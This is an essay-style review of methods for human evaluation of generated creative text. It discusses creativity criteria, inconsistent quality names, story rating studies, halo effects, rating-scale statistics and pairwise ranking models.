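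In their tutorial, Lamb and colleagues begin with the reason for building the system, drawing several possible purposes from an earlier study of music programs by Pearce and others. If the poems are the programmer's own art, critics and exhibitions are suitable ways to evaluate them. If the program is a tool, its makers should say beforehand who will use it and what would count as success. A program that tests a theory, whether about a poetic style or how poets think, needs a hypothesis that the results could refute, and average ratings of how much people like the poems rarely refute one.

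### Text, process or reader

Teams that do want to measure creativity face an old dispute about whether to judge only the output or also how it was made. Ritchie, whose criteria Jordanous criticised, argues that the output is enough, because we normally judge people's creativity by what they make and can't reliably observe how they made it. If someone invents a new method, we can judge the method as another product.

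In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) tells a story about two paintings at an exhibition, both of what look like random dots. One artist explains that each dot is a friend, with its colour showing how she feels about them and its position how close they are. The other says that he dabbed on random colours. A visitor wants to buy the first painting but can't remember which one it is, and goes home with neither. Colton thinks this is perfectly reasonable, even though the paintings look alike, because people value the process as well as the object.

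He therefore proposes that a program must come across as skilful, appreciative and imaginative before anyone calls it creative. But almost any program can seem to have these qualities if its maker describes it generously. Lamb and colleagues cite Ventura's thought experiment about a program that produces random pixels and keeps an image if something similar exists online. Its maker could call the random search imagination and the comparison appreciation.

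A third view places creativity in an audience's response. In its strong form, which Lamb and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Csikszentmihalyi, creativity exists only in the interaction between a creator and the people who judge the work, so it can change after the creator's death. Colton, Cook and colleagues later called creativity an "essentially contested concept" in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, which makes it important to know whether someone is observing the process or consuming the product.

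The dispute matters less for some kinds of text. *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, a position statement that shares Colton's title, concedes that people can appreciate a joke without knowing how it was produced. Poems probably fall between jokes and conceptual art. A reader who learns that the Finnish program swapped words in a poem by Kailas may like the result just as much, but will surely think it less original. Researchers who ask about originality should therefore report what their raters knew about the process. That knowledge may matter less when raters are asked whether a poem is pleasant to read.

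### When readers' reactions are enough

If subscribers enjoy a daily poem, its publisher may not care whether the enjoyable part came from the algorithm, the training data or a lucky accident. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar worry that people read more into a text than the program put there, but reading things into poems is a large part of what poetry readers do. Lamb and colleagues, who generally prefer expert judges, accept that surveying non-experts may be right if the system is meant to entertain them.

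For a product, this reply seems correct. A publisher choosing between two generators needs to know which one its readers prefer, and a perfect score for consonance is of no use if they prefer the other one. Sometimes the readers' reaction is itself the design goal. *Introducing Aspects of Creativity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2020) describes a system built to write poems that elicit particular emotions. Ten readers judged poems from each emotion category. For a system like this, asking what readers feel also tests whether the method works.

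The reply fails when researchers claim that a particular part of their program made the poems better. Readers' enjoyment of a Finnish poem about snow might come from the word network or from Eino Leino's writing. The team could test this without asking readers about the topic. They could generate 50 poems with the network and 50 from the same passages with random words in the right grammatical forms, then ask readers which version of each they prefer. A clear preference for the first set would show that the network improves the poems. It wouldn't show why, since readers might prefer words that belong together without noticing that the poem is about snow.

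## What qualities are raters asked to judge, and do the words mean the same thing in each paper?

Researchers agree very little about what to call the qualities they ask raters to judge. In the 23 papers from 2020, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found that five qualities came up most often, each under several names.

| Quality | Names in the papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | coherence, semantics, meaning, understandability | 9 |
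| Emotional value | emotivity, enjoyment, engagement, evoked emotions, funniness | 8 |
| Syntactic correctness | fluency, grammaticality, quality of language, syntax, readability | 7 |
| Novelty | novelty, originality, surprise, unpredictability, and their opposite, typicality | 5 |
| Relevance | relevance, relatedness | 5 |

Meaning is the most common quality, yet it appears in only nine of the 23 papers. Three of the five papers that evaluate relevance are by the same two researchers, who write about headlines. Many other criteria fit none of the groups, including singability, timelessness and the therapeutic value of writing a song.

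The groups are also rather loose. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar point out that understandability isn't quite the same as meaning, and that readability belongs partly with meaning and partly with correctness. Emotional value seems the loosest of the five, since a poem about a funeral can be full of emotion without being enjoyable, and a joke can be very funny without moving anyone. The paper on puns asked raters how funny a pun was and whether they had laughed, and a rater who groaned at a clever pun could answer the two questions differently.

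### Coherence and novelty

One of the stories that Sathya and colleagues showed to readers takes place in a Tokyo convenience store at three in the morning. The cash register breathes, the expiry dates on the rice balls run backwards, and the cans of coffee melt and drip time. A rater who has to score its coherence could reasonably take that to mean any of these:

- The sentences connect, so that it is clear who "he" is and what each "but" contrasts with.
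- The events come in an order that makes sense.
- The story doesn't contradict itself.
- The events could happen in the real world.
- Everything in the story serves one idea or mood.
- The reader can follow what is going on.

The same reader could give the story a 5 for coherence if she took the word to mean unity of mood, but a 1 if she took it to mean that the events could happen.

Novelty is even harder to judge, because a text can only be new in comparison with something. The rater might compare a poem with everything she has read, with other poems on the same subject, or with the text the program started from. She might also call a poem novel because the last line wasn't what the first lines led her to expect, which is closer to surprise. And she has to decide whether new wording is enough or whether the idea must be new too.

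Raters cannot make some of these comparisons. Suppose a program writes the same striking poem every time it runs. If 200 people each read one copy, they may all call it highly original, and only someone who sees several outputs will notice the repetition.

Asking about typicality instead of novelty doesn't help much. In the 2012 Finnish questionnaire, raters judged how typical a text was as a poem, which Hämäläinen and Alnajjar treat as the opposite of novelty. But a text can be untypical because it breaks with convention or because it is incoherent.

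### New, surprising and valuable

Boden's definition of creativity partly addresses this difficulty by treating novelty as only one of three distinct conditions, alongside surprise and value. For example, tomorrow's weather forecast is new but seldom surprising, while a story that turns out to have been a dream may surprise a child even though the device is very old.

The third condition is there because random text can easily satisfy the other two. A program that picks words at random will soon produce "umbrella seventeen the of quietly", which is probably new and certainly hard to predict. If a team measures originality only by counting unusual word combinations, this program will score higher than most poets.

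Requiring value excludes the random words, but each team still has to define value. The researchers who took their criteria for text adventure games from Boden's theory asked about originality, unpredictability and, as their measure of value, the player's sense of accomplishment. That measure suits a quest but makes little sense for a haiku. *CLIN* describes Marco and colleagues' rubric for short stories, which also draws on Boden and includes "anthology potential", a more literary idea of value. For Sathya and colleagues, a story's value lies mainly in logical events and a beautiful style.

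These choices affect the results. Sathya and colleagues told a language model to write some stories for maximum novelty, with bizarre metaphors and non-linear time, at the expense of anything else if necessary. On scales from 1 to 7, these surreal stories, which include the convenience-store story, had the highest average for novelty of the four types in the study (5.29) and tied for the lowest for value (4.34). However, raters judged value partly by whether events followed a clear sequence, so a dreamlike story was bound to lose points whether or not it was any good. The low value score therefore does not by itself show that novelty comes at the expense of quality.

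### 204 names for 71 qualities

The confusion over names extends beyond creative text. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for qualities in the 165 papers on text generation they reviewed. They then grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to measure, which left 71 distinct criteria.

Besides using different words for the same quality, researchers give the same word several meanings, so a list of synonyms would not solve the problem. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 different meanings, or combinations of meanings, for fluency, ten for readability and eight for coherence. Coherence meant well-ordered content in some papers, appropriate content in others, and fluency and grammar in at least one. Fluency was among the most common names in the papers, but it ranked joint seventh when Howcroft and colleagues counted the qualities that researchers had measured.

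Researchers usually left out the question that raters answered, and in 279 of the 478 evaluations (58 per cent) they didn't define the criterion either. In 98 evaluations, about a fifth, they didn't name it. Among the questions that were available, Howcroft and colleagues found 50 that mentioned two to four criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text was. Raters can't answer such a question well if they find a text grammatical but hard to read.

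The figure of 71 is uncertain. In the team's coding test on ten papers, agreement about criteria was even lower than agreement about answer formats, with an alpha of 0.12. It rose to 0.19 for pairs, and to 0.25 for the five people who agreed best with the others. Some of the disagreement arose because one person matched a name to a single criterion and another matched it to several. The team revised its instructions again after this test, but another group would surely get a somewhat different number. It seems safer to conclude that there are far fewer qualities than names, and that specialists often can't tell from a paper which quality its raters judged.

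### A standard list and its gaps

Some of the same researchers have since tried to provide a standard vocabulary. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) expands the 71 criteria to 111, each with a definition, an example from the literature and sample questions for raters. QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy) first appeared as an online browser in 2024. In their conference paper on it, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) list 114 criteria, drawn from surveys of 933 evaluation experiments.

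Three decisions determine where a criterion belongs:

1. What the judge compares the output with: nothing else, the input, a target output, or something outside the system, such as a user or other texts.
2. Whether the quality is a matter of correctness, of goodness, or of a feature that has no fixed good end.
3. Whether the judgment is about form, content or both.

In QCET, Belz and colleagues classify coherence as a kind of goodness that concerns content and can be judged from the output alone. They define it as how well the content hangs together. They list the ordering of the content and the links between its parts under coherence, and consider both necessary but not sufficient for it. Several other possible meanings of the word have their own entries. A story that contradicts itself lacks internal consistency, one that defies common sense lacks semantic correctness, and one that nobody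 can follow lacks understandability. A team using QCET's definition could therefore tell its raters to ignore details that defy common sense, such as a breathing cash register, when they score coherence.

There is no entry called novelty or originality. The closest match is a feature called similarity or dissimilarity to a non-target reference, meaning a text that the output isn't supposed to reproduce. Belz and colleagues give the example of measuring how new a scientific article is by how much it differs from the articles it cites. The feature would suit a team comparing a generated Finnish poem with the Kailas poem it came from.

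Belz and colleagues classify an evaluation by the question put to raters. In one of their examples, raters were asked whether a native speaker could have produced a sentence. They class this as a judgment of the output alone because the question mentions nothing else, even though the raters could also see the input and a rival output. This rule suits the question "How original is this poem?" less well. It would class the answer as a judgment of the poem alone, but nobody can judge originality without a comparison. Raters have only their memories to compare the poem with, and two raters won't remember the same poems.

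Belz and colleagues treat how humorous a text is as a feature of the text, while an effect on the user's emotions depends on something outside it. The two questions about puns, one about funniness and one about laughter, would therefore fall into different branches and count as different criteria, which seems right.

Belz and colleagues built the list from what NLP researchers already measure, and most of those researchers don't work on poems. The missing entry for novelty therefore doesn't mean that Belz and colleagues think originality is unimportant. Yang and colleagues used QCET's list of 111 criteria and had to add creativity and five other entries. They had a language model match the criteria in recent papers to the list using only the criteria's names. Two people checked 155 of the results and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These scores show that the model handled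 the names sensibly, but if researchers use "fluency" to mean 15 different things, a count of papers that mention it still mixes different qualities.

### Three sets of criteria for stories

Criteria designed only for stories should in principle be clearer, because their designers have just one kind of text to think about. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, found no consensus on which criteria to use for generated stories and proposed six: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. They chose these six from work in the social sciences and describe them as comprehensive and "orthogonal", which means each should measure something the others don't.

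Chhun and colleagues used the six criteria to build HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories with ratings. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which reuses the collection, gives the details. For each of 96 short prompts, HANNA has one story by a person and one by each of ten systems. Three crowd workers rated every story from 1 to 5 on each criterion, giving 19,008 ratings. The human stories scored highest on all six criteria. The best system was a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but researchers can still use the criteria.

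Chakrabarty and colleagues instead had expert readers judge 48 stories using 14 yes-or-no tests. They adapted these from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, psychological tests from 1966 that distinguish originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. *CLIN* reports that stories by language models did much worse on these tests than stories by professional writers. The work first appeared in 2023, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

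"Fluency" is a particularly confusing term because the Torrance tests use it differently from most research on text generation. In most of that research, a fluent text is one that reads smoothly, but in the Torrance tradition, fluency concerns ideas. *CLIN*, which borrows three of the four Torrance qualities for short Persian texts, had raters score fluency as the diversity of ideas used to convey the topic. A clumsy sentence could score well by this definition if it contained many different ideas. Fluency scores from *CLIN* and from a paper on headlines would therefore measure unrelated things.

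Sathya and colleagues published the most recent of the three sets in 2026. It has four components, called adherence, novelty, technical value and resonance. Readers rate their agreement with 11 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the six HANNA criteria have a fairly close counterpart in this set.

| Component | Statement, in short | Nearest HANNA criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The story stayed on the topic | Relevance |
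| Adherence | It captured the tone it was supposed to have | None |
| Novelty | The vocabulary and descriptions were creative and avoided clichés | None |
| Novelty | The plot or premise felt fresh for this topic | None |
| Novelty | The story took unexpected turns | Surprise |
| Technical value | It was engaging, and I wanted to read to the end | Engagement |
| Technical value | The style was beautiful and pleasing | None |
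| Technical value | Events made sense and followed a clear sequence | Coherence |
| Resonance | It made me feel a specific emotion | None |
| Resonance | I felt a connection or empathy with the characters | Empathy |
| Resonance | It was thought-provoking or offered a meaningful perspective | None |

HANNA's sixth criterion, complexity, covers how intricate a story is and has no counterpart in the 2026 study. HANNA also lacks a separate criterion for style, which the 2026 readers rated directly.

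Papers that use the same names for qualities can still group them differently. Sathya and colleagues list engagement under technical value, while Hämäläinen and Alnajjar count it as emotional value. Both treat surprise as part of novelty, but Boden treats it as a separate condition. Readers therefore need to know which qualities a "novelty" or "value" score covers, and a paper that reports only the score leaves this out. For example, Sathya and colleagues' value score averages the ratings for style and logical sense and excludes the engagement question.

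The statements are public and fairly concrete, and they show that "coherence" in this study mainly means a logical sequence of events. But a few combine two ideas. For instance, a reader might feel empathy with a grieving computer but no personal connection to it.

### Creative or enjoyable?

For this study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 12 stories of about 400 words on three topics (an AI shutting itself down, the convenience store and a thief opening a safe) and in four tones (surreal, clinical, melancholic and witty). Readers said how much they enjoyed their story and how creative they found it, then responded to the 11 statements and judged its creativity again.

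Sathya and colleagues used regression to estimate how well each of the 11 answers predicted the overall ratings. Empathy was the strongest predictor of enjoyment, with 20.8 per cent of the weight, but had less than 1 per cent of the weight for creativity. Fresh vocabulary had 17.6 per cent of the weight for the second creativity rating and 4.5 per cent for enjoyment. Two teams could therefore prefer different systems if one asks whether stories are creative and the other asks whether people like them.

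The result for empathy is plausible, since readers can care about a character in a very conventional story. The result for vocabulary is harder to interpret. Of the eleven statements, only the one about vocabulary contains the word "creative", which also appears in the overall question. Some readers may have answered both the same way because of the shared word.

The creativity ratings also changed after readers had gone through the 11 statements. Clinical stories, written in cold technical language, gained 0.30 points on average, while melancholic ones lost 0.21. In the first ratings, resonance had 31 per cent of the weight and technical value 30 per cent. In the second, technical value rose to 37 per cent and novelty to 27, while resonance fell to 22. Sathya and colleagues conclude that people respond first to emotion and later to originality and craft. But their two analyses differ on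 which of those matters more on reflection. Technical value comes first in the regression, while novelty comes first in a second analysis, which looks for the order in which qualities come into play.

Reflection may not have caused the change, either. All the readers answered the statements between the two ratings, so we can't know whether the ratings would have changed anyway if some readers had just waited a few minutes. The second question asked whether they "still" considered the story creative, which may have encouraged them to stand by their first answer. The shifts were also small, at 0.2 or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

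Readers disagreed most about stories with middling averages. Across the 12 stories, the higher the average creativity rating, the less the individual ratings varied (a correlation of −0.71 for the first ratings and −0.74 for the second). This is partly because an average close to 7 leaves little room for low ratings. An average of 4.5 often came from readers with quite different opinions rather than readers who all found the story so-so.

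Each story had only 8 to 11 readers, so all the figures for individual stories are imprecise. With ten readers, one person who answers 1 instead of 7 lowers the average by 0.6. The weights for the 11 statements are also uncertain, because the answers tend to rise and fall together and it is hard to separate their effects with only 115 people. The difference between creativity and enjoyment is large enough to take seriously, but confirming it would require a bigger study with stories from more than one model.

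### Do raters separate the criteria?

A questionnaire with 11 statements is only worth using if readers judge each statement separately. They might instead form a general impression of the story and let it influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, the questionnaire would mostly measure whether people liked the story, which a single question could do with less work.

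Researchers usually check how closely the ratings for different criteria follow one another. For *CLIN*, the researchers calculated the correlations between the average ratings for their six qualities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings for two qualities rank the texts in exactly the same order.

| Pair of qualities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Originality and creativity | 0.58 |
| Creativity and attractiveness | 0.57 |
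| Originality and attractiveness | 0.56 |
| Fluency and elaboration | 0.48 |
| Emotion and attractiveness | 0.43 |
| Emotion and elaboration | 0.42 |
| Creativity and emotion | 0.33 |
| Creativity and fluency | 0.29 |
| Creativity and elaboration | 0.25 |

Ratings of originality, creativity and attractiveness are closely related, but creativity ratings are much less closely related to ratings of how many ideas a text contains or how fully it develops them. If raters had only a general impression of each text, all these ratings should be strongly related, and to about the same degree. The researchers conclude that the qualities are related but not interchangeable, and they warn against treating the pattern as proof of separate underlying qualities.

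Their caution is justified, because unreliable ratings make correlations look smaller than they are. If errors in the two sets of ratings are independent, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is the share of variation in the averages that reflects real differences between texts. Suppose it is 0.6 for both creativity and originality. Even if the raters treated them as exactly the same quality, the observed correlation would be about 0.6, which is close to the 0.58 in the table. On the same assumption, the 0.25 for creativity and elaboration would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.42, so those two would still be different. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a rater in a bad mood may mark a text down on everything, and that pushes correlations up.

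A high correlation between two criteria is also ambiguous. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so a story with a fresh plot may also have better sentences. The human stories in HANNA came first on all six criteria, either because of a halo effect or because people in 2022 wrote better stories than machines in every respect. *CLIN* leaves out flexibility, the fourth Torrance quality, because earlier studies had found it so closely correlated with fluency that measuring both was redundant. Leaving it out is a sensible way to shorten a questionnaire, but the correlation doesn't show whether the two qualities are the same or just usually occur together.

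Sathya and colleagues have better evidence, because they had the model write stories meant to be strong in one component and weak in others. They aimed for adherence in stories with a clinical tone, resonance in melancholic ones, novelty in surreal ones and technical value in witty ones.

| Component | Surreal stories | Witty stories | Melancholic stories | Clinical stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
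| Adherence | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.88 | 5.95 |
| Novelty | 5.29 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.46 |
| Resonance | 4.16 | 4.54 | 5.03 | 3.54 |
| Technical value | 4.34 | 4.93 | 5.15 | 4.34 |

The clinical stories came first for adherence and last for resonance, while the surreal ones came first for novelty and last for adherence. If readers had formed only a general impression, they would have put the four tones in the same order in every row. So they can separate at least some of these components when the stories differ sharply.

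The separation was incomplete, though, because the melancholic stories scored higher on technical value (5.15) than the witty ones (4.93), which should have scored highest. The melancholic stories may really have been better written, or readers who were moved by a story may also have given it credit for its style.

Sathya and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers within a component rise and fall together. It ranged from 0.69 for adherence to 0.82 for resonance. These values are respectable, but raters' general impressions of a text would also produce high values by making all the answers rise and fall together.

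A more direct test would change only one quality. A team could shuffle the paragraphs of ten stories, then have one group of readers rate the originals and another group rate the shuffled versions. Ratings for the order of events should drop sharply. The vocabulary would be the same in both versions, so a drop in its ratings would show how much readers let one quality affect their judgment of another.

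## What does a score on a rating scale tell us?

Raters who agree on what originality means still have to turn their opinion of a poem into a number. If a rater gives one poem a 4 and another a 3, she presumably finds the first more original. The numbers don't show how much more original, or whether another rater with the same opinion would have chosen the same numbers.

### Order and distance

Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, like places in a race, where the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. The rise from 10 to 15 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 25, so it makes sense to average temperatures. Averaging places in a race is harder to justify, because it assumes that a first and a third place are worth the same as two second places.

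Researchers usually average ratings, which can hide disagreement. A poem gets a mean and median of 3 whether ten readers all give it a 3 or five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. An anthology editor would probably want to know which had happened, and a count of each rating would show it.

An average also depends on what each step of the scale is worth. Suppose three raters give text A the scores 4, 4 and 4, and text B the scores 5, 5 and 2. The texts tie at 4 if the steps are equal, but not otherwise:

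| Value of the answers 1 to 5 | Average for text A | Average for text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 4.5 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 would suit raters who give a 5 only to outstanding texts. The values in the bottom row would suit raters who think a 5 is barely better than a 4 but use a 2 for real failures. All three sets of values keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which set is right.

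One text has a higher average than another, whatever the steps on the scale are worth, if at least as large a share of its ratings reach every point and a larger share reach some point. The new version of the invented poetry program described at the start doesn't meet this condition. It had more ratings of 4 or above than the old version (60 to 40) but fewer 5s (none to 30). Its average is higher with equal steps (3.6 to 3.3) but lower if a 5 counts as 7 (3.6 to 3.9). Anyone can check this from the counts of each rating, which is a good reason to publish them.

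Percentages require a further assumption about where zero is. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compares stories that language models wrote after receiving all their instructions at once with stories they wrote while receiving them one by one. Raters gave the first group an average of 3.51 for structure and the second group 2.99. Dividing 2.99 by 3.51 suggests that the models kept 85 per cent of their structure. The figure is 79 per cent if the lowest rating, 1, counts as zero, as it does in the paper's own combined score.

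### One question or several

A true Likert scale, which combines a person's agreement with several statements, avoids some of these problems. For originality, the statements might be "I have never read a poem like this", "The images surprised me" and "The poem avoids clichés".

The argument for adding up one person's answers to several statements is that she probably means much the same by "agree" each time, though some statisticians don't accept even that. Averaging different people's answers to a single statement is harder to justify, because one person's step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger than another's. For single questions, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, therefore suggest using the median or the most common answer.

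A review of 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences on text generation found that 48 used rating scales, 37 used what the reviewers counted as Likert scales, and 50 used other methods. Only one of the 37 combined the answers to its questions, as a Likert scale is supposed to. The other 36 analysed each question separately.

Amidei and colleagues also inferred from the statistics used in each paper whether the researchers were treating the scores as ordinal or interval. Researchers treated the scores as interval in 68 of the 85 papers with either kind of scale, and justified this in only three of them. They treated the scores as ordinal in 14 papers, and the remaining three papers didn't give enough information to tell. In 64 papers, the type of scale was either not named or named imprecisely.

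Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Amidei and colleagues cite Norman, who found that standard tests are quite robust with ordinal data, and Liddell and Kruschke, who give examples in which such tests miss real differences, find false ones or misjudge their size. Amidei and colleagues knew of no robustness studies on generated text. Dismissing every average of five-point ratings therefore seems too strong, but a small difference between averages needs some defence. One option is ordinal regression, which treats a rater's opinion as continuous and estimates the cut-off points between answers, so the steps don't have to be equal.

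Using several questions per criterion still seems unusual. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed papers from two conferences in 2018. Only 34 per cent of the papers with a human evaluation reported how many ratings they used for each criterion, and the most common number was one. Sathya and colleagues' component scores for stories are closer to a true Likert scale, since most average a reader's agreement with several statements.

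### Points, labels and the middle

The words on a scale can change what a number means. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 20 people rated humorous captions as "not funny", "slightly funny", "moderately funny", "funny" or "very funny". Four of the five labels are for captions that are at least slightly funny, so a 3 is mild praise, whereas it would be neutral on a scale from "very unfunny" to "very funny". The researchers took an average above 3.0 to mean that raters found the captions more than moderately funny, which makes sense only with these labels.

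If a scale has labels only at its ends, raters have to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 4 means. Labelling every point leaves them less to decide, but it doesn't make the steps equal. The step from "not funny" to "slightly funny" may well be larger than the step from "funny" to "very funny".

The middle option is a particular problem because people can choose it for unrelated reasons. A rater might give a poem a 3 because it is average, because its brilliant first half and terrible second half cancel out, or because she has no opinion. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) describes a scale from 0 to 3 with a description for each value, which has no middle, so even undecided raters have to lean one way or the other. A separate "I don't know" option would at least distinguish raters who have no opinion from those who find a poem average.

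A scale with more points lets raters express smaller differences, if they can perceive them. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that raters judging readability and coherence were least consistent with numbered scales and more consistent with continuous ones. That study was about conversation, where a reply can fail to make sense, so the advantage of continuous scales may not carry over to rating the originality of poems.

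### Strict and generous raters

Suppose one rater gives three poems the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same poems 3, 4 and 5. They agree about the order, but a 3 is one rater's best score and the other's worst. This difference in strictness doesn't affect a comparison between programs if both raters read everything. If the strict rater reads mostly the old program's poems and the generous one reads mostly the new program's, the new program will look better than it is.

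Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from her scores, which turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. They can also divide by each rater's standard deviation to get z-scores, so that a rater who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than one who stays between 3 and 4.

The study of incremental instructions included the first adjustment as a check. The differences between the two kinds of story stayed exactly the same for four of the five qualities. They had to, because all three raters had scored every story, and subtracting the same number from all of a rater's scores can't change the differences between those scores. Only the difference for characterisation, which raters could mark as not applicable, changed, rising from 0.19 to 0.21. The check therefore doesn't show how differently the raters used the scale.

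Normalising scores removes a genuine difference if the generous rater really did read better poems, because it subtracts her average. It also removes any evidence of overall quality, since the adjusted average is zero whether the poems are good or bad. Normalising needs several texts per rater, so it would have been impossible in the study by Sathya and colleagues, where each reader saw one story. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that z-scores don't fix unequal steps either.

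### From wins to a ranking

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of strict and generous raters, because each of them simply chooses the better text. Researchers then need a way to turn the choices into a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength, s, and the chance that readers prefer A's text to B's is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Say A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats C in 20 of 30. A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. If no one has compared A and C directly, the model predicts that A will beat C six times out of seven. Researchers often convert the strengths to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A ratio of three to one is a lead of about 191 Elo points. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* to rank AI models on adverts, landing pages and other visual work, with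 creative professionals as judges.

Comparing every pair becomes a lot of work, since four systems require six comparisons per prompt and ten require 45. TrueSkill, another ranking method, reduces the work by updating its estimate of each system after every comparison, changing it more when the result is more surprising.

These models assume that all the systems can be placed on a single line from weakest to strongest. If readers prefer A to B for its jokes, B to C for its plots and C to A for its style, no set of strengths will fit all three preferences. A win also counts the same whether the loser was nearly as good or unreadable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that people may reject a system that wins more than half its comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a program could win 60 comparisons out of 100 and produce gibberish in the other 40.

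Pairwise choice also produces a winner when both texts are bad, as Hämäläinen and Alnajjar observed, so a program could win every comparison and still be useless. Letting raters declare a tie, as in the joke comparisons in *HumorRank* (2026), helps when the texts are equally good or bad, but a tie between two terrible jokes looks the same as a tie between two excellent ones. *Frankentext* (2025) reports both separate judgments of 30 stories and comparisons of 20 pairs.

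Without a tie option, a choice can suggest a preference that barely exists. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with two small language models acting as judges. Their average scores for the competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was significant. The models still picked winners when asked to choose, and often reversed their choices when asked again. People may be more consistent, but they can't express indifference in a forced choice either.

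Raters agree more often when the texts they compare are further apart in quality. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts picked the funnier of two cartoon captions. Any two experts agreed 77 per cent of the time when the captions came from ranks 10 and 1,000, and 68 per cent of the time when they came from ranks 30 and 300. Guessing would produce about 50 per cent agreement. A study can therefore raise its agreement by using easier pairs.

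### Best and worst, magnitudes, and yes or no

In best–worst choice, raters see several texts, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. A simple score for a text is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A poem that appears ten times and is picked as best four times and worst once gets 0.3.

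This method is efficient for headlines or haiku, but a rater who reads four long stories may have forgotten the first by the end. It also loses the order of the texts in the middle and, like pairwise comparison, can't show whether any of them is good. Full rankings recover the middle order but take more effort. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which readers ranked alternative endings for 120 narratives by how surprising they were.

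In magnitude estimation, raters judge how much better or worse one text is than another. A reference text gets a fixed score, say 100, and raters give 200 to a text that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) combined this with ranking by having raters score all the systems' outputs relative to one another. They tested the method on 100 short texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, with three crowd workers rating each text.

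The table shows the intraclass correlation for each method, first when raters judged all three qualities in one task and then when they judged each quality in a separate task. Higher values mean more consistent ratings.

| Quality | Task | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Combined | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
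| Overall quality | Combined | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality | Separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Combined | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When raters judged the three qualities separately, RankME was the most consistent method for all of them. But separating the tasks mattered at least as much as changing the scale. For overall quality, it raised the consistency of the ordinary six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41. When raters judged the qualities together, RankME was less consistent than plain magnitude estimation for overall quality, and the six-point scale was the most consistent of the three methods for informativeness.

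Novikova and colleagues also reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ran TrueSkill on them. The systems came out in the same order as before for all three qualities, so the sizes of the scores added nothing to the ranking. Those sizes may also be hard to interpret for creative text. A reader can often say which of two poems is more original, but it's not obvious what it would mean for one to be two and a half times as original.

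Yes-or-no tests don't require the assumption that the steps on a scale are equal. If seven readers out of ten call a poem original, 70 per cent is a meaningful figure. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 14 such tests for stories. But these tests don't measure degree, so a masterpiece and a poem that is just original enough both pass. Strict raters will also still set a higher bar than generous ones. And adding up the tests a story passes assumes that they all matter equally, so that an original plot, for example, counts for as much as a believable character.

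### Can ratings reverse a preference?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that average ratings can be higher for the system that people like less. In their framework, borrowed from economics, a text has a utility for a reader, meaning how good it is for her, and a rating estimates that utility. A text generator is like a lottery whose prizes are texts. Averaging the ratings estimates the lottery's expected utility, and ranking systems by this average assumes that people prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

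Even when the steps on a scale are equal, average ratings can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a reader's enjoyment runs continuously from 0 to 5 and she rounds it up to get a rating. She enjoys two stories by system X at 3.1 each, and two by system Y at 3.9 and 2.9. Y has the higher average enjoyment, 3.4 to 3.1. But she gives X two 4s and Y a 4 and a 3, so X has the higher average rating, 4 to 3.5. On a five-point scale this can happen only if the true difference is less than one point, but differences between competing systems are often that small. A slider from 0 to 100 makes the possible error much smaller.

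Averaging across people also requires them to agree on what the ends of the scale mean. One reader may use only 0 to 10 on a hundred-point scale while another uses 90 to 100. In translation, researchers can fix the ends by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect version, but there is no agreed best possible story to show them. Finally, people may not care about the average. A company might prefer a slightly duller program to one that occasionally writes something offensive.

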